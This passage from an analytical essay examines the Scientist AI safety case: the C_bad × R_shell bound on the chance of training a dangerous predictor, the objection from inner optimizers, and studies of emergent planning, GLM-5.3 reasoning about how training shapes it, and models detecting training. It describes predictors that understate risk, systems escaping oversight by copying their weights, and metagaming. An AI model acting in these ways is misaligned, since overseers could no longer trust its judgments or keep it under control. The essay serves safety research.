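The extra computation could still be small. A network with a goal could reuse the planning machinery it already needs to predict people. It might only need to recognize a rare kind of query, and do no planning of its own until one arrived. The computation argument is therefore strong against a network that is always planning an elaborate scheme, but weak against one that understates the risk in a few unusual cases.

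## How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor could have a fairly low loss and still be dangerous. They argue that such predictors are a tiny share of all possible predictors and that training has no particular tendency to find them. This is their main answer to the 2019 argument about inner optimizers, which they cite.

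They define a dangerous predictor by its effects. Developers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Both probabilities come from the exact posterior, not from the predictor's own estimates. The definition applies whether the harm comes from an inner optimizer or from ordinary errors that happen to combine, so nobody has to decide what counts as a goal inside a network.

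The argument has three premises. The first is that serious harm requires many coordinated wrong answers. To help a system escape oversight, for instance, the predictor would have to wrongly rate a series of steps as safe, across many queries or users. The second is that predictors that make such coordinated errors are rare, even among those that score well. The third is that training doesn't favor these predictors, because consequence invariance removes any training signal that would reward one outcome in the world over another.

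### The bound

To compare predictors of similar quality, Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into loss bands, each containing those whose training loss falls in the same narrow range. They then define two quantities.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, with each network weighted by how likely random initialization is to produce it. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. For example, if one in a million networks in a band is dangerous before training and one in a thousand trained networks in that band is dangerous, C_bad is at least 1,000.

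Their Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Within any band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the resulting fractions, weighted by the probability that training lands in each band. It therefore can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

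The bound depends heavily on both factors, as some invented numbers illustrate. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. With the same R_shell and a C_bad of 100 million, the bound is 10 percent. If C_bad is above a billion, the bound is greater than one and rules nothing out.

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that both factors are small. The proof doesn't use consequence invariance, so the same inequality would hold for a network trained by reward, as long as its C_bad was finite. The case for the Scientist AI therefore depends on its C_bad being much smaller than that network's. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate because networks with random weights almost never predict well, so a random sample would contain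 practically none from the bands that matter most.

They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. That result doesn't cover a predictor whose training stopped before that point, which is the case the objection is about.

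### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous predictors would be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severe harm to 100 healthy users requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns in each user's conversations, or 10,000 errors. Suppose also that 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the fraction of the band that makes all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, which is 10^−20,000. They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale.

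Their appendix makes the idea more precise. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Fixing the loss fixes the arrow's length but leaves its direction open. Suppose every direction is equally likely, and m of the d dimensions matter for the harm. On average those m dimensions account for a share m/d of the arrow's squared length. The chance that they account for some larger share v or more is at most

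exp(−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities v and m/d.

To illustrate the appendix's formula with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 of a million dimensions matter and that a predictor becomes dangerous when those 10,000 have twice their average share of the error. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then below one in 10^849. If only ten dimensions matter and danger again begins at twice their average share, the bound rises to about 14 percent, though it would be lower if the ten errors had to be very large. In this model, a huge number of possible queries makes dangerous predictors rare only if the harm requires many errors or very large ones.

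### One cause behind many errors

Both calculations treat a predictor's errors as independent, but a network computes all its answers with the same weights, so one feature of the weights can cause thousands of related errors. An inner optimizer is the extreme case, because a single goal could produce every error the harm requires. If one in a million networks in a band had such a goal and could act on it, R_shell would be at least one in a million, whether the harm required ten errors or 10,000.

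A simple fault could have a similar effect even if the predictor had no goal. If the predictor estimated the same chance of harm whether or not the guardrail released an answer, the guardrail would release every answer.

Bengio and colleagues expect broad failures like this one to show up in the loss. They require that guardrail queries make up a minimum share of training. Suppose that share is 1 percent, and on all those queries the predictor reports a 1 percent chance of harm when the posterior probability is 90 percent. This adds about 0.038 nats to the average loss, ten thousand times as much as the same error on one query in a million. Training would probably correct it. But an inner optimizer could limit its errors to the few kinds of query its plan needed, which would add far less to the loss. They concede in the appendix that the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie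 mostly in directions that barely change the loss.

The Explainer provides a second check, because training penalizes contradictions among the probabilities of the statements it proposes. A false verdict of "safe" would therefore need consistent supporting statements, and people could read the chain of statements for signs of a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues still worry about an inner optimizer, because they admit that a network may encode beliefs it can't express in such statements. They argue that the optimizer would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare. Their argument assumes that R_shell is small, which is doubtful if the errors all serve a single inner goal.

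### How few errors would be enough

The theorem is meant for harms that don't happen by chance. Bengio and colleagues give examples, such as a system escaping oversight by copying its weights to an outside server, and say each would take false judgments across many queries or users. The number of false judgments needed depends on the other protections in place. If a plan has to pass the guardrail fifty times, with people checking the results in between, three wrong judgments do little to advance it. Approving one command might be enough if the guardrail is the only check on another AI system that can already reach the server.

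Another AI system could also supply the coordination. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a million, at random. An agent that tried ten million variants of a harmful action would get about ten approved, even though the predictor had no goal. Bengio and colleagues leave such adversarial queries to future work.

Small risks can add up even when every judgment is correct. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail for a whole deployment, stays within the safety limit.

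The objection and the replies offer arguments and examples about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, but no measurements. Developers can influence this likelihood more easily than the other disputed points, because they can add independent checks so that no single approval is enough.

### Does good prediction favour inner optimizers?

If learning to predict well also produces inner optimizers, either factor in the bound could be large. R_shell would be large if a substantial fraction of low-loss networks were dangerous inner optimizers. C_bad would be large if gradient descent reached those networks much more often than random sampling of low-loss networks would.

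Bengio and colleagues argue that training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Training responds to features such as the size of the gradient, the remaining errors and the curvature of the loss. For C_bad to be large, these features would have to distinguish the dangerous networks in a band from the others. Bengio and colleagues expect them to be poor at distinguishing the two, but don't prove it. The ability to plan is an obvious candidate, since it could both lower the loss and help a network pursue a harmful goal.

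Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry about inner optimizers, but in *Conditioning Predictive Models* they call training a predictive model the easiest inner-alignment problem they know of. Their main reason is that prediction is a simple goal. A network that already has a good model of the world needs little extra information to encode "predict the next observation", but a great deal to encode "satisfy human preferences". Deceptive alignment becomes more likely when some long-term goal is much simpler than the intended one, and few goals are much simpler than prediction. Training a network to predict the next word also rewards it less for learning about its own situation, and does not directly reward it for pursuing long-term goals.

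Hubinger and colleagues add three caveats. A predictor must also encode how its data relate to the world, but a deceptive network might avoid storing this relation by working it out only when needed. Gradient descent might repurpose the planning machinery that a network uses to predict people, especially if developers add reinforcement learning. An honest predictor might also search internally for a useful algorithm and end up running a harmful one.

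Their 2023 argument applies only partly to the Scientist AI. They considered networks that predict observations, such as the text of a web page, but the Scientist AI must also estimate facts that aren't directly recorded in any data, such as whether a claim is true. Its intended goal may therefore be harder to encode, which would weaken the argument from simplicity. But the design leaves out the reinforcement learning that worried them most.

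### Planning inside trained networks

Experiments on language models show that some planning arises in networks trained mainly by prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These models were instruction-tuned after learning to predict text, so they are not pure predictors. Hanna and Ameisen counted a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word caused it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

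In one test, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen then searched the models for features that represented the planned word. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases a model had gotten right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases a model had gotten wrong.

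Longer plans were rare. When asked to complete rhyming couplets, the largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. Changing its internal features for the rhyme produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so those features helped determine the last word. But the words before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn and appears only after a model has exhausted simpler ways of reducing the loss. Training by prediction may also discourage planning. At each step, the model is given the correct previous word even if it would have chosen a different one, so it never has to continue from its own bad choices. They expect more pressure to plan when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs.

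Failing to find planning is weak evidence that a network has none. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, a 2026 study of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, tried six standard methods of redirecting the model's rhymes, and all six failed. One could make the model answer "Berlin" instead of "Paris" with a probability of 39 percent, but its probability of redirecting a rhyme stayed below 0.5 percent for all 20 groups of rhymes. Only a method that split the network's activity into many separate features revealed the planning.

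Networks can also learn to search from examples. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient descent can produce a form of depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying another. The training data were selected examples with the reasoning written out step by step. In the construction, a network with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions networks in which researchers have found planning for block-moving games, but those networks learned from reward.

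These results support the claim that prediction can produce planning, and that larger networks do more of it. They don't show that prediction produces goals about the world. The language models planned a later word, and the search networks looked for a path in the problem they had been given. The Scientist AI's predictor has less use for planning later words, because it returns a single number. None of the experiments measured how often planning comes with a harmful goal, so they don't provide an estimate of C_bad.

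### Reasoning about training in GLM-5.3

Deceptive alignment also requires a network to consider how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that a current language model occasionally does this. They noticed the behaviour at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, while reading transcripts from standard tests of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. The model sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect harmful ones.

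Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 with reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task is tested or scored. OpenAI also observed elaborate metagaming in one of its own models by the end of reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI's training would include no such rewards, so the finding is weak evidence about a predictor trained from scratch. It is more relevant to LawZero's early versions, which will adapt existing language models and could inherit such habits from them.

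### Tests of the two factors

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces the safety case and describes it as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". Bengio and colleagues propose ways to test those assumptions.

To test the claim that R_shell is small, researchers would train many predictors from different random starting weights, record the loss band each one ends up in, and search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers could also add random noise to each training step, so that each run moves among networks of similar loss and samples the band more widely.

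For C_bad, researchers would choose a harmless property to stand in for danger and compare predictors with similar losses. They would check whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, differs between predictors with and without that property. If it does, training could be favouring the predictors that have it. The stand-in is informative only if it arises in the same way as real danger. A planted error on certain queries, for example, might behave differently from an inner goal.

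Confirming by testing that the risk is very small would take an impractical number of training runs. If researchers trained 1,000 predictors and found none dangerous, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million runs and a test that never missed a dangerous predictor. Researchers could do many more runs with small models, but these might lack the planning ability that causes the concern.

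As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of either factor. The most relevant experiment listed there predates the safety case and concerns whether language models can detect signs of training. LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The researchers either switched off some of the activity, as a training technique called dropout does, or added random noise. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. A network might therefore recognize training from its own internal activity, even if the query contained no sign of it. Developers could remove this clue by training without dropout.
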